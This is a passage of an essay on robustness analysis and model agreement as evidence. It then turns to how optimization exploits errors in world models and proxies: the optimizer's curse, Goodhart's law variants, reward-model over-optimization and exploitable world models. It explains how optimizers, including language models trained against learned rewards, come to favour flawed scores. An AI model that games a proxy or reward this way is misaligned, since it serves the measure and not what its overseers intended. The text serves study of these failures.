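where S measures how much more often the two reports occur together than they would if they were unrelated. The formula has no place for the fact that a report came from a model or from an experiment. Dethier concludes that we should judge agreement by the same probabilities in both cases.

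Suppose each of two networks predicts a wall in 90% of the places where there is one and in 10% of the places where there isn't. Each report of a wall then has a strength of 9. If we start with even odds and the networks' predictions are otherwise unrelated, two such reports give odds of 81 to 1, or about 99%. But if the second network always predicts the same as the first, its report adds no information, so the last term in the formula is 1/9 and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

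Some philosophers think models are a special case because they contradict one another. At most one of a set of rival models can be correct, whereas two thermometers can both be working. Dethier replies that only the accuracy of the models' outputs matters, and outputs can be accurate even if the assumptions behind them are false. Newton's physics and general relativity contradict each other, but their predictions agree very precisely for a wide range of events. World models should be judged the same way, since an engineer who relies on a component is relying on its output.

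Dethier also answers the objection that models add no new data. Repeating an experiment with the same equipment reduces random error but not error caused by a fault in the equipment. Using different equipment helps with that second kind of error. With unlimited data, another run on the old equipment would add nothing, but a run on different equipment would still help. Dethier identifies robustness with this benefit of changing equipment, which he thinks models can also provide.

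Lehtinen disagrees about how far the comparison goes. Repeating an experiment can be worthwhile, but deriving a result twice from the same assumptions teaches nothing. Trained networks fall somewhere between. Like repeating an experiment, retraining a network from a different random starting point is informative because it can give a different prediction, but it leaves any shared fault in place.

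Shared faults are a problem for experiments too. If every experiment in a series uses the same doubtful instrument, their agreement doesn't rule out a defect in it. Dethier thinks philosophers have been unfair to models by comparing their weakest cases with the best experimental ones, such as the physicist Jean Perrin's many ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. But he admits that agreement will probably be less useful as evidence with models in practice. As scientists learn more about something, they gain more ways to measure it, but it becomes harder to build a new model that fits everything known and still differs from the existing ones. It is also often very hard to judge how much evidence an extra model adds. Climate models are so complex, and their parts so interconnected, that nobody can say with confidence how much evidence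 their agreement provides.

The calculation with two networks assumed the figures of 90% and 10%. In practice, an engineer would get such figures by comparing the networks' predictions with real walls, and the figures would hold only for places like those in the comparison. A planner may steer the agent into unfamiliar parts of the maze where the networks are wrong far more than 10% of the time. Dethier's argument shows what agreement can add after someone has checked the models against the world, so it is compatible with Orzack and Sober's point that someone has to check.

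Robustness analysis can therefore show which assumptions a result depends on, but it can't by itself show that those assumptions are true. Knowing which assumptions matter is still useful when testing takes a lot of time or money. Suppose an engineer finds that forty planned routes all depend on a certain key opening a certain door, and that none depends on the colour of the walls. The engineer would then learn more about the routes by trying the key once than by training five more networks on the same recordings.

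## How different must the models be?

Group selection is natural selection between groups of organisms, in which groups with a certain trait last longer or start more new groups than others. In the 1970s, most leading evolutionary theorists thought it was too weak to matter, and the mathematics seemed to support them. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve models of group selection in 1978. In almost all of them, it had significant effects only under extreme conditions, which should be rare in nature.

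Wade also ran experiments on laboratory populations of flour beetles, where group selection was strong enough to overwhelm opposing individual selection under a wide range of conditions. Wade then went back to the models and found five common simplifying assumptions. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. One was that a trait depends on a single gene. Another was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, even though differences in reproduction have a stronger effect. All five were unrealistic, and each on its own made group selection look weaker than it is.

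This is Wimsatt's main example of pseudo-robustness, in the 1981 essay that Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*. The models came from different biologists, some of them sympathetic to group selection, and most of their other simplifications differed. They looked like just what Levins had asked for. Wimsatt's explanation is that the modellers all tended to think of a group as a mere collection of individuals. Mistakes that come from a shared habit of thought are systematic, so they don't cancel out when more people build models. (Beetles in a laboratory can't show how common group selection is in the wild, but they do show that the models were wrong about how strong it can be.)

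A routine robustness test could easily have missed the problem. If every model makes at least three of the five assumptions, any two models share at least one, but there may be no assumption that all twelve share. Each assumption also weakens group selection by itself, so a biologist who replaced one might well have got the same result from the others. Testing the assumptions one at a time would then have shown, correctly, that no single one was needed, even though together they produced the result.

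### What a shared assumption costs

Suppose that five models all yield a certain result. If the result is true, each model is certain to yield it. If the result is false, each model still yields it with probability 0.3. If we start from even odds and the models' errors are independent, the probability that the result is true is

1 / (1 + 0.3⁵) = 1 / 1.00243 ≈ 0.998

Now suppose there is a 0.2 chance that some assumption in all five models forces them to yield the result, whether or not it is true. If the result is false, the chance that all five yield it anyway is

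0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.202

and the probability that the result is true falls to 1/1.202, or about 0.83.

| Models that agree | Independent errors | 0.2 chance of a shared assumption that forces the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 69.4% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 83.3% |

As the number of models grows, 0.3ⁿ approaches zero but the 0.2 stays the same, so the probability can never exceed 1/1.2, or 83.3%. After five models, almost all the remaining doubt is about the shared assumption, and more models of the same kind can't reduce it. If the modeller found grounds to lower the 0.2 to 0.02, the original five models would give a probability of about 98%.

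### Can models with a common core be independent?

In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) defend a condition for independence between models that they proposed two years earlier. Roughly, given that the result is true, the chance that one model yields it should be the same whether or not another model does. These are the chances a modeller would assign before anyone has done the derivations.

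Kuorikoski and his co-authors take one of their examples from economic geography, where a standard result is that firms cluster together when transport costs are low, economies of scale are high and market power is strong. Some models assume that transport costs rise linearly with distance. Others use "iceberg" costs, as if a fraction of the goods melted on the way. Both assumptions are false in detail, but they share the realistic idea that sending goods farther costs more. Kuorikoski and his co-authors only require the false parts to be independent, which in practice means that a modeller has no prior reason to think they would distort the result in the same way.

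The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova raised two objections in 2011. The first is that modellers never remove all the idealizations, so they can't claim to have found a real causal mechanism. For instance, the ecologist Henry Horn tested whether the results of a model of forest change depended on dead trees being replaced immediately, but he left other false assumptions untested. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that no model is free of idealizations, and that by this standard a model with a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant would not represent gravity at all. They agree that testing one assumption isn't enough to make a result credible, but they think confidence can grow as a community of modellers tests more.

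Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's second objection is that models are rarely independent in practice. Modellers choose assumptions that give them the theorem they want, and they often work in the same mathematical framework. Kuorikoski and his co-authors partly accept the point about frameworks, but they think the opposite is more likely for assumptions, because researchers have an incentive to show that a rival's result is fragile. The history of group selection suggests that this incentive isn't always enough. Even biologists sympathetic to group selection built models whose assumptions worked against it.

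Harris (2021) argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that the condition fails in principle as well as in practice. Suppose an ecologist knows that a general poison has increased the prey in a lake, but doesn't know why. The ecologist then learns that a model in which predators and prey limit each other yields this result, and can now reasonably expect the same result from a second model with the same core. So the first derivation changes the probability of the second, even though the ecologist already knew the result was true. This happens whenever models share a core, as they do by design in Levins's method.

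Harris contrasts this with weighing yourself on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers. If they all show 300 pounds, your weight explains the agreement, because it causes each reading. A lake doesn't cause the output of an equation in the same way. So anyone who treats models as instruments has to give a reason, in each case, to think the models would agree on the result if it were true. A good record of predictions could be such a reason, so Dethier's comparison between models and radar guns can survive this objection.

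The calculation with five models satisfies the condition, but only because each model was certain to yield a true result, so nothing could make that more likely. Suppose instead that, if the result is true, there is a 50% chance that all five models yield it and a 50% chance that none does. The models are then completely dependent when the result is true, but if their errors are still independent when it is false, the probability that the result is true after all five yield it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.00243), or 99.5%.

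Dependence is far more harmful when the result is false. The shared core can also cause this dependence, since an incomplete core may lead every model to the same false result. The 0.2 in the calculation must therefore cover both the core and any auxiliary assumptions the models share.

Harris also considers a more plausible condition, that the models be independent given that the robust theorem is true. An ecologist who already knows that the core produces the result in nature would expect it from both models, so the first derivation would be less informative about the second. But most models also share auxiliary assumptions, which makes them dependent again. Kuorikoski and his co-authors had pointed to simulations of individual animals, which share almost none of the auxiliary assumptions of Volterra's equations. Harris replies that two models can be dependent even then. If an ecologist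 thinks at most one of two formulas for the predators' catch is adequate, success with one formula is a reason to doubt the other.

*Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts that the original condition fails, and argues that this is a good sign. After one derivation, we begin to suspect that the core is responsible for the result, so we expect the second model to yield it too. A second derivation strengthens that suspicion, so confidence can increase even though the models are not independent. High confidence still requires showing that no false assumption is responsible.

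In the transport example, deriving the result with both kinds of cost shows that it doesn't depend on the straight line or the melting. The result could still depend on the idea that costs rise with distance, because both models assume it, and this is a problem only if the idea is false. The numbers in the table fit this reply well. Agreement between models that share a suspect assumption can raise the probability from 50% to 83%, but more agreement of the same kind won't make the result nearly certain.

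### Different methods can make the same mistake

People often judge independence by how different the methods are. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this *ontic independence*, where the methods rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. They distinguish it from *conditional probabilistic independence*. Two results have this second kind if each supports a hypothesis and, whether we assume the hypothesis is true or false, learning one result doesn't change the probability of the other. They discuss evidence from observation and set models aside, but the distinction is useful for models too.

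The usual worry is that methods that look different share a step. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, and in cells preserved in several ways. Biochemists purified mesosomes from several species and spent years trying to find out what the structures did. Most scientists now think that preparing the samples created them.

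A conclusion can still be true when all the evidence for it relies on a shared step. In 1944, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance passing hereditary traits between bacteria in their experiments. Critics pointed out that all six tests used the same purified material, which could have contained up to 5% protein. They were right that this weakened the evidence, but the substance was DNA.

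More surprisingly, Stegenga and Menon claim that completely different methods can also mislead. In their invented murder case, half the suspects come from La Jolla. A detective finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both of which must be the murderer's. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others for each feature. Either clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. A detective who treated the clues as independent within each group would have calculated 69%.

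The hair and blood tests share no equipment or theory, so comparing the methods would not have revealed this, and it took information about the suspects to find it. Similarly, an engineer can list many differences between two neural networks without learning whether they make errors on the same inputs.

Models can share assumptions safely if the assumptions are well established. Stegenga and Menon give the example of two methods that both rely on the physics of light. If scientists are practically certain of that physics, it isn't a likely source of a shared error.

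Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, goes further and denies that agreement has any special value as evidence. In one example, several witnesses report the same six characters on a taxi's licence plate. Their agreement can hardly be chance, but they are all wrong because the driver has a trick plate that hides the real number. Hudson also offers a *reductio ad absurdum*. If we assume a claim is true, repeating an experiment with some trivial change counts as an independent test of it, so scientists could raise their confidence to its limit just by repeating the experiment this way.

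The trick plate is a good example of a shared error, but the second argument considers only what happens if the claim is true. Stegenga and Menon also require independence if the claim is false, and near copies of an experiment are not independent in that case because they share the same faults. In the calculation above, the five models with a shared assumption are independent if the result is true, yet their support still stops at 83%.

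### Ruling out other explanations

In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains in water kept moving. He first suspected that their unusual shape was the cause, but pollen from other plants moved too. The cause could still have been a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter. He then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited such experiments when he argued that unseen movements within the fluid cause the motion.

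Many of these experiments used the same liquid and differed only in what was floating in it, so they could easily have shared a fault. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, concludes that accounts based on independence miss what makes such a series convincing. He proposes that a new test or model is different in the relevant way if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones did not. The favoured hypothesis must strongly predict that the result will appear again, and the rival must strongly predict that it won't. If the result does appear, the favoured hypothesis gains support, and it gains more if the rival was plausible to begin with and fitted the earlier results well.

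To add much evidence, a new model needs to differ from the earlier ones only in the assumption that may have forced their result. In our calculation, after five models agree, the main alternative explanation is that a shared assumption forced the result. A sixth model with the same assumption raises the probability that the result is true only from 83.2% to 83.3%. If the sixth model instead lacks that assumption and would yield a false result with probability 0.3, its agreement raises the probability to 94%. For the same reason, a thirteenth model of group selection would have been most informative if it had dropped all five of the assumptions that Wade found.

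Someone has to think of the rival model first, which is hard because people can't deliberately leave out an assumption they don't know they are making. The group selection models went unchallenged for years because their shared assumptions seemed natural.

### Climate models

Climate scientists often treat agreement among models as a reason for confidence. A rough survey by Pirtle and colleagues, which Schupbach cites, found 118 articles in six leading journals since 1990 that did so. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd pointed to 14 global models that all include rising greenhouse gases as a key cause of warming, and argued that their agreement helps show that these gases actually cause warming. The philosopher Wendy Parker is more cautious. She observes that people feel agreement about the extent of future warming should increase confidence, even though it isn't at all clear how to interpret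 the results of a set of such models.

All climate models use the physics of heat and moving fluids, which is so well established that sharing it does no harm. Clouds are a more serious problem because the models typically divide the atmosphere into cells 50 to 100 kilometres wide, which are too large to represent clouds directly. Modellers instead estimate the effect of clouds from large-scale conditions in each cell. This technique is called *parameterization*, and both its equations and the numbers in them are uncertain. Modelling centres borrow code from one another, so several models with different names can share the same doubtful treatment of clouds.

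The philosopher Eric Winsberg applies Schupbach's account to this case. Suppose a model predicts that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 2 °C. One rival explanation is that the model's treatment of clouds produced this prediction. If a second model with a different treatment of clouds also predicts more than 2 °C, that explanation loses support. Ryan O'Loughlin objects that real climate models differ in so many ways that nobody can say which rival explanation a new model rules out.

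Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, thinks that even Winsberg's simplified example fails. Movements in a fluid can explain why pollen moves, but the fact that the planet will warm by more than 2 °C can't by itself explain why a computer program predicts it. The explanation must also include that both models are adequate for detecting that warming, by more than luck. But the two models make incompatible assumptions about clouds. If a scientist thinks this incompatibility matters, they will conclude that at most one model can be adequate, which rules out the explanation. If they think it doesn't matter, both models were bound to give the same answer, so the second one can't rule anything out.

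Harris says that a scientist who is unsure whether the clouds matter faces the same problem, but this step is less convincing. Such a scientist can give some probability to both models being adequate, and some to the first model's result coming from its treatment of clouds. The second model's agreement would then favour the explanation that both models are adequate over the one based on clouds. It might not make the warming itself more probable, though, because both models could also be wrong together.

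Harris allows that agreement among climate models may still have some value. Each additional model that agrees might make it more likely that at least one adequate model supports the shared result. Suppose that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, and an investigator who doesn't know which one questions them one by one. They all name the same suspect. With each answer, it becomes more likely that the real witness is among those who have named that suspect.

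Using several models works only if they cover the plausible possibilities well enough that at least one is adequate. Climate scientists have tried to measure how closely their models are related, and they often assume that a set with more varied structures deserves more confidence. But as Harris points out, two models that differ only in how they treat clouds may cover more of the important uncertainty than two that differ in many less important ways.

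## Why does optimization turn small errors into large ones?

Suppose a world model scores 1,000 plans, and a planner picks the one with the highest score. The plans' true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the plan's true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution, so the model is as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it. On average, the chosen plan has a score of about 4.6 but a true value of only about 2.3.

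A plan usually ranks first because it is good and because its error happens to raise its score. The errors of all 1,000 plans average roughly zero, but the winning plan's error averages 2.3.

### The selection formula

Let m be the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, and let s² be the variance of the errors. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), and on average a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of any plan's score is true value. For the winning plan, this gives

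average score = m × √(1 + s²)

average true value = m / √(1 + s²)

For n plans, m is about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). With 1,000 plans, m is 3.24. If s² = 1, the score is 3.24 × 1.414 = 4.6 and the true value is 3.24/1.414 = 2.3.

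Averaging several models makes s² smaller. If k models each have errors with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has the variance

s² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

| Models | s² | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Ten, with independent errors | 0.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Ten, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.55 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
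| A perfect model | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Independent errors mostly cancel when models are averaged, so the average of ten models with independent errors comes close to a perfect model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models recovers only about a third of the value that a single model loses. Adding more models would hardly help, because the error variance s² can't fall below 0.5.

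Searching harder widens the gap between the chosen plan's score and its true value. With 10 plans to choose from, the plan that one model ranks highest scores 2.2 and is worth 1.1. With a million plans, the top plan scores 6.9 and is worth 3.4. The true value still rises, so in this example searching harder always helps, as long as nobody mistakes the score for the true value.

Decision analysts call the gap the *optimizer's curse*, after Smith and Winkler's paper *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In one of its examples, three options are all worth 0, and the highest of three unbiased estimates averages 0.85. If the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If they are three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007)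 corrected.) The disappointment is therefore largest when the options are equally good and it doesn't matter which one is chosen, so a score can be badly inflated without leading to a bad choice.

The standard remedy is a Bayesian correction that shrinks each score toward the value expected before seeing it. In the example with 1,000 plans and one model, this halves every score, which corrects the forecast but leaves the same plan on top. The order changes only if the model is less reliable for some plans than for others. A score of 4 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 2, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.1 shrinks to 2.7 and ranks higher. To apply the correction, the engineer has to know how large the errors are for each kind of plan, including rare errors that may never have come up in testing.

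### When a few errors are very large

Rare, large errors can matter more than all the others when errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an error, and a plan scores 10. If values and errors both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the plan most likely has a true value of about 5 and an error of about 5. Now suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is about 1/x³ for large x. An error above 10 then occurs in about one in 1,000 plans, while a true value above 5 still occurs in only one in 3.5 million. Nearly every plan that scores 10 is therefore an ordinary plan with a huge error.

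*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies language models trained against a learned reward, but its theorem applies to any score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, then as the required score rises, the average true value of the plans that reach it approaches the average of all plans, which is what picking at random would achieve. If the error is light-tailed, the average true value of the plans that reach the required score rises without limit, provided that plans' true values have no upper limit.

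Returns in real tasks usually have limits, so no planner reaches the heavy-tailed extreme. A milder version of the problem can arise from only a few large errors. Suppose everything is as in the first example, except that one plan in 1,000, regardless of its true value, triggers a fault in the model that adds 20 to its score.

| Plans searched | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
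| 100 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.3 |

Suppose a model overestimates the value of one plan in 1,000 by 20. A search through 100 plans usually includes none of these faulty plans. A search through 1,000 has an almost two-in-three chance of including at least one, which then wins because of the error. A search through a million includes about 1,000 faulty plans and picks the best of them, so the winner's true value recovers. This recovery depends on every error being the same size. If the errors have a heavy tail, a larger search keeps finding larger ones. Averaging ten models would shrink an error that only one of them makes from 20 to 2, but an error that all ten share would keep its full size.

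Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome if the errors depend on the true values. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the model is exactly right about any plan worth more than 1 or less than −1. For the ordinary plans in between, its errors average 0 and have a standard deviation of 2. A plan can score above 6 by really being worth that much, which happens about once in a billion plans. It can also do so by being ordinary and lucky, which happens about once in 800. The plans with scores above 6 are therefore almost all ordinary, and are worth about 0.4 on average. (The paper says that this average approaches 0 as the required score rises. It seems to approach 1 instead, since the search still favours the better of the ordinary plans, but the excellent plans lose out either way.)

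Economists and computer scientists discuss these effects as *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which optimizing the measure too hard is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper shows that the tail of the error's distribution determines which form applies. Like the theorems on heavy and light tails, its analysis assumes that the error is independent of the goal.

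Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. When goal and error both follow bell curves, they find that the share of a very high score that is true value is

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the true values, b the variance of the errors and c the covariance between them. With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this is one half, as in the first example. They call this case *benign*, because the true value keeps rising even though, among the top plans, a higher score says less and less about which plan is better. They assume that a is larger than b, and the assumption matters. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −0.25, so the plans with the highest scores are worse than average. The model's errors are then large, and run against the true values strongly enough to reverse the order.

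In one constructed case, the plans with the lowest true values tend to have the largest errors. True values average 1 and can't fall below 0. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², plans that score above 100 are worth about 0.0001 on average. With a lighter tail, where the chance is 1/x³, they are worth about 0.000001. A large error is a stronger sign of a low true value here when large errors are rarer, so engineers can't judge the danger from the tail alone.

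There is some empirical evidence about tails, but it comes from reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts and found them mostly consistent with light tails. Yet other researchers had found that optimizing against small reward models eventually makes the results worse. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and value explains the difference.

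*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the error is the gap between a formal objective and human intentions that no one can write down. This argument is weaker for world models, because an engineer can try a transition and measure how far the result differs from the prediction. But rare errors are hard to find by sampling, so engineers have the least data on the errors that decide the outcome.

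### Four kinds of failure and the errors behind them

In the examples so far, each plan had a fixed error, and the search only chose among the plans. An agent also moves into new situations and changes the world. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal. The last column of this table gives a matching world-model error for each.

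| Variant | What breaks the link | Example in a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the measure also selects for noise | Random errors due to limited data |
| Extremal | Extreme values of the measure occur in situations where the old relationship no longer holds | A model of a robot arm learned at low speed, and a plan that moves the arm at full speed |
| Causal | Intervening changes the relationship between measure and goal | A model trained on recordings in which lit rooms contain people, and a plan that turns on a light to make someone appear |
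| Adversarial | Other agents with their own goals respond | A model of traffic learned before other drivers had any reason to react to the agent |

Averaging models works best against regressional errors, because noise tends to differ from one model to the next. But if the recordings contain only slow movements, ten models of the robot arm may all err in the same direction at high speeds, and averaging them would not remove that error.

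Extremal failures have two sources. A model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the world may work differently in the new region. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is the relationship between height and wind speed, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so someone who learned the correct relationship near the ground could still be wrong higher up.

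A causal failure can happen even when the model describes the present correctly. A company with a perfect map of wind speeds may build so many windmills in the windiest area that they slow the wind there, making the map wrong.

### Variables that the model leaves out

World models also leave things out. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth examines what can happen when a measure of value does the same. Neth starts from a model by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In this model, a state of the world consists of several features, such as happiness and beauty, each with a lowest possible level. Increasing any feature uses more of a fixed budget. The *proxy*, the measure that someone maximizes, ignores at least one feature.

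When features compete for the same resources, maximizing a proxy drives every feature it ignores to its lowest possible level. Suppose the proxy measures happiness but not beauty. If any beauty is left, giving up a little of it frees resources that can increase happiness and raise the proxy, so the proxy isn't yet at its maximum.

This need not be bad, since the ignored features might not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a mathematical condition, *Compactness*, under which maximizing the proxy becomes as costly as you like. Neth objects that the harm follows only if the ignored features can fall far enough, and that the condition wrongly excludes any measure of value with a lower limit. He suggests two conditions to replace it:

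- *Minimal Balance.* In every best possible state, at least one ignored feature is above its lowest level. Maximizing the proxy then never leads to the best state.
- *Actual Balance.* Some ignored feature is above its lowest level now, and any state that reduces it to that level would be worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

Suppose that x units of happiness and y units of beauty cost 2ˣ + 2ʸ, that the budget is 20, and that the true value is x + y. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximizes happiness alone gets 4.25 units of it and no beauty. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 if they started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if they started with 2 of each. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, but Actual Balance holds only in the first.

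Neth writes about values, but a prediction can be incomplete in the same way. If a robot's world model doesn't represent battery wear, the predicted return is the same however fast the battery wears out, so a planner will accept any amount of wear for the slightest gain in speed. An engineer can use Actual Balance to check an omitted variable by asking whether the robot would be worse off than it is now if that variable went to its worst level.

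The argument covers only the end point of a complete optimization, not how soon the harm begins. It also assumes that the agent can always trade a feature the proxy ignores for one it counts. Neth considers several remedies, such as changing the proxy over time or stopping when things start to get worse. Stopping requires someone to notice the decline, which he thinks is often hard. Noticing it should be easier with a world model, because the agent can compare its predicted return with the return it got. Using several proxies at once also helps, but they may all leave out the same feature, as can world models that agree with each other.

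### Nearly every wrong model gets some pair of policies wrong

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it reverses the order of some pair of policies. Almost every imperfect model does this, even when the agent can choose from only some of the possible policies. Roughly, this holds if the set of available policies includes one whose action probabilities can all change slightly in any direction without taking it outside the set.

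Suppose an agent can adjust two action probabilities, A and B. The actual return rises by 3 for each unit of A and by 1 for each unit of B, while the model predicts 3 and 2. The model is right about A and right that raising B helps, but it overestimates how much. If the agent raises A by 0.01 and lowers B by 0.02, the actual return rises by 0.01 while the predicted return falls by 0.01, so the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair.

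A change like this exists wherever the *gradients* of the actual and predicted returns, the directions in which each rises fastest, aren't exactly aligned. If they are aligned throughout even a small region of policies, the paper proves that the two models rank all policies identically. The proof relies on a policy's return being a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, since the gradients of two such functions can't be aligned throughout one region but not elsewhere. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies therefore doesn't help.

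The theorem doesn't imply that a planner will run into a reversed pair, or that the reversal will be large enough to matter. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often optimizing a wrong reward does harm in many small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as the optimization pressure increased.

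One explanation for why optimization turns small errors into large ones is geometric. The policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which to climb. If the directions for the true and wrong rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, climbing in the wrong reward's direction improves both returns at first. When the climb reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and continue along the face, and the new direction may lower the true return. More optimization pressure means more turns, and so more chances for this to happen. The picture doesn't carry over directly to world models, because a wrong transition model changes the shape of the solid.

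Wrong rewards and wrong world models also differ when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost any such list, there is a wrong reward that still distinguishes between some policies but never ranks a worse one above a better one. Its only error is to treat some unequal policies as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small condition missing from that proof and shows that transition models have no matching guarantee.

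The counterexample has two states, each with one rewarded action. One policy always takes the rewarded action, a second takes it in only one of the states, and a third never takes it. The policies rank in that order whatever the transitions are, so no wrong model can rank them differently and there is nothing to exploit. It is still an open question what makes a finite list of policies safe in general. If the list is short, though, an engineer may be able to try every policy in reality.

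### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Small reversals are nearly unavoidable, so it makes sense to ask how large they can be. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models *ε-exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. The possible size of a reversal depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of γ, the *effective horizon* is h = 1/(1 − γ), which is also the highest possible return if no step earns more than 1.

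Let δ be the model's error at its worst transition, measured as the share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states. The *simulation lemma* limits how far the predicted return of any policy can be from its actual return. In its tightest form, which Sam Lobel and Ronald Parr proved in 2024, the limit is

h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

The following example reaches this limit exactly. An agent earns 1 point for every step it spends in a certain room. One action always keeps it there, while another drops it through a trapdoor with probability 0.01, after which it earns nothing. With an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action earns 11 points and always taking the risky one earns 11/1.1 = 10. If the agent's model swaps the two actions, the agent chooses the risky one and loses 1 point. With an effective horizon of 101, the returns are 101 and 50.5, so the same 1% error in each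 transition makes the agent lose half of what it could have earned.

If the two models disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each way, then the predicted return of at least one of these policies must be wrong by more than ε. So reversals larger than ε can't occur as long as the limit in the lemma is no greater than ε. Solving for the horizon gives the *safe horizon*:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

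For a tolerated reversal of 1 and a model error of 0.01, this is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. For an error of 0.0001, it is (2 + √40,000)/2 = 101 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore lengthens the horizon only about ninefold, and reaching 1,001 steps would require an error of 0.000001. A simpler, slightly too cautious rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

The limit is this severe partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the possible return grows. If the designer instead accepts reversals of up to a tenth of the highest possible return, the same lemma allows about 12 steps with an error of 0.01 and about 1,112 with an error of 0.0001.

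The guarantee covers the worst case, so the actual reversals can be much smaller. The paper compares pairs of three-state models with an effective horizon of 10. In one pair, δ was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, although the guarantee allowed up to 8.79. In another, δ was lower, at 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35. A third model, which mixed the true transitions with 30% random movement, ranked all the policies in the comparison correctly. A small δ limits how large the reversals can be, but a large δ is little help in predicting their size.

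The worst-case definition also means that a single bad transition can raise δ to its maximum. In the maze with one false gap, the model puts all the probability on the wrong cell at that transition, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + ε. A model that was wrong about all 400 transitions would have the same δ and safe horizon.

The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, and the paper leaves continuous environments to later work. This matters for robots because if a model predicts that an arm will stop at one exact point and the arm stops a millimetre away, δ is 1. Engineers would need a measure of error that counts near misses as small.

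### An optimizer chooses the question

Robustness analysis compares the predictions of different models on the same question. Ecologists, for example, have used it to study what a general poison does to predators and prey. An optimizer instead uses a fixed set of models to evaluate thousands of possible plans, and keeps the plan with the most favourable prediction.

For a plan picked at random, the average score from the ten models with correlated errors is too high about as often as it is too low. For the plan with the highest average out of 1,000, it is too high by 1.4 on average, and about 1.3 of this is error that all ten models share. But the models' scores for the winning plan are typically no more spread out than their scores for any other plan. This is because the spread depends only on the errors they don't share, and when the errors follow bell curves, selecting for a high average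 leaves the spread unchanged. An engineer who checked whether the models agreed about the winning plan would notice nothing unusual.

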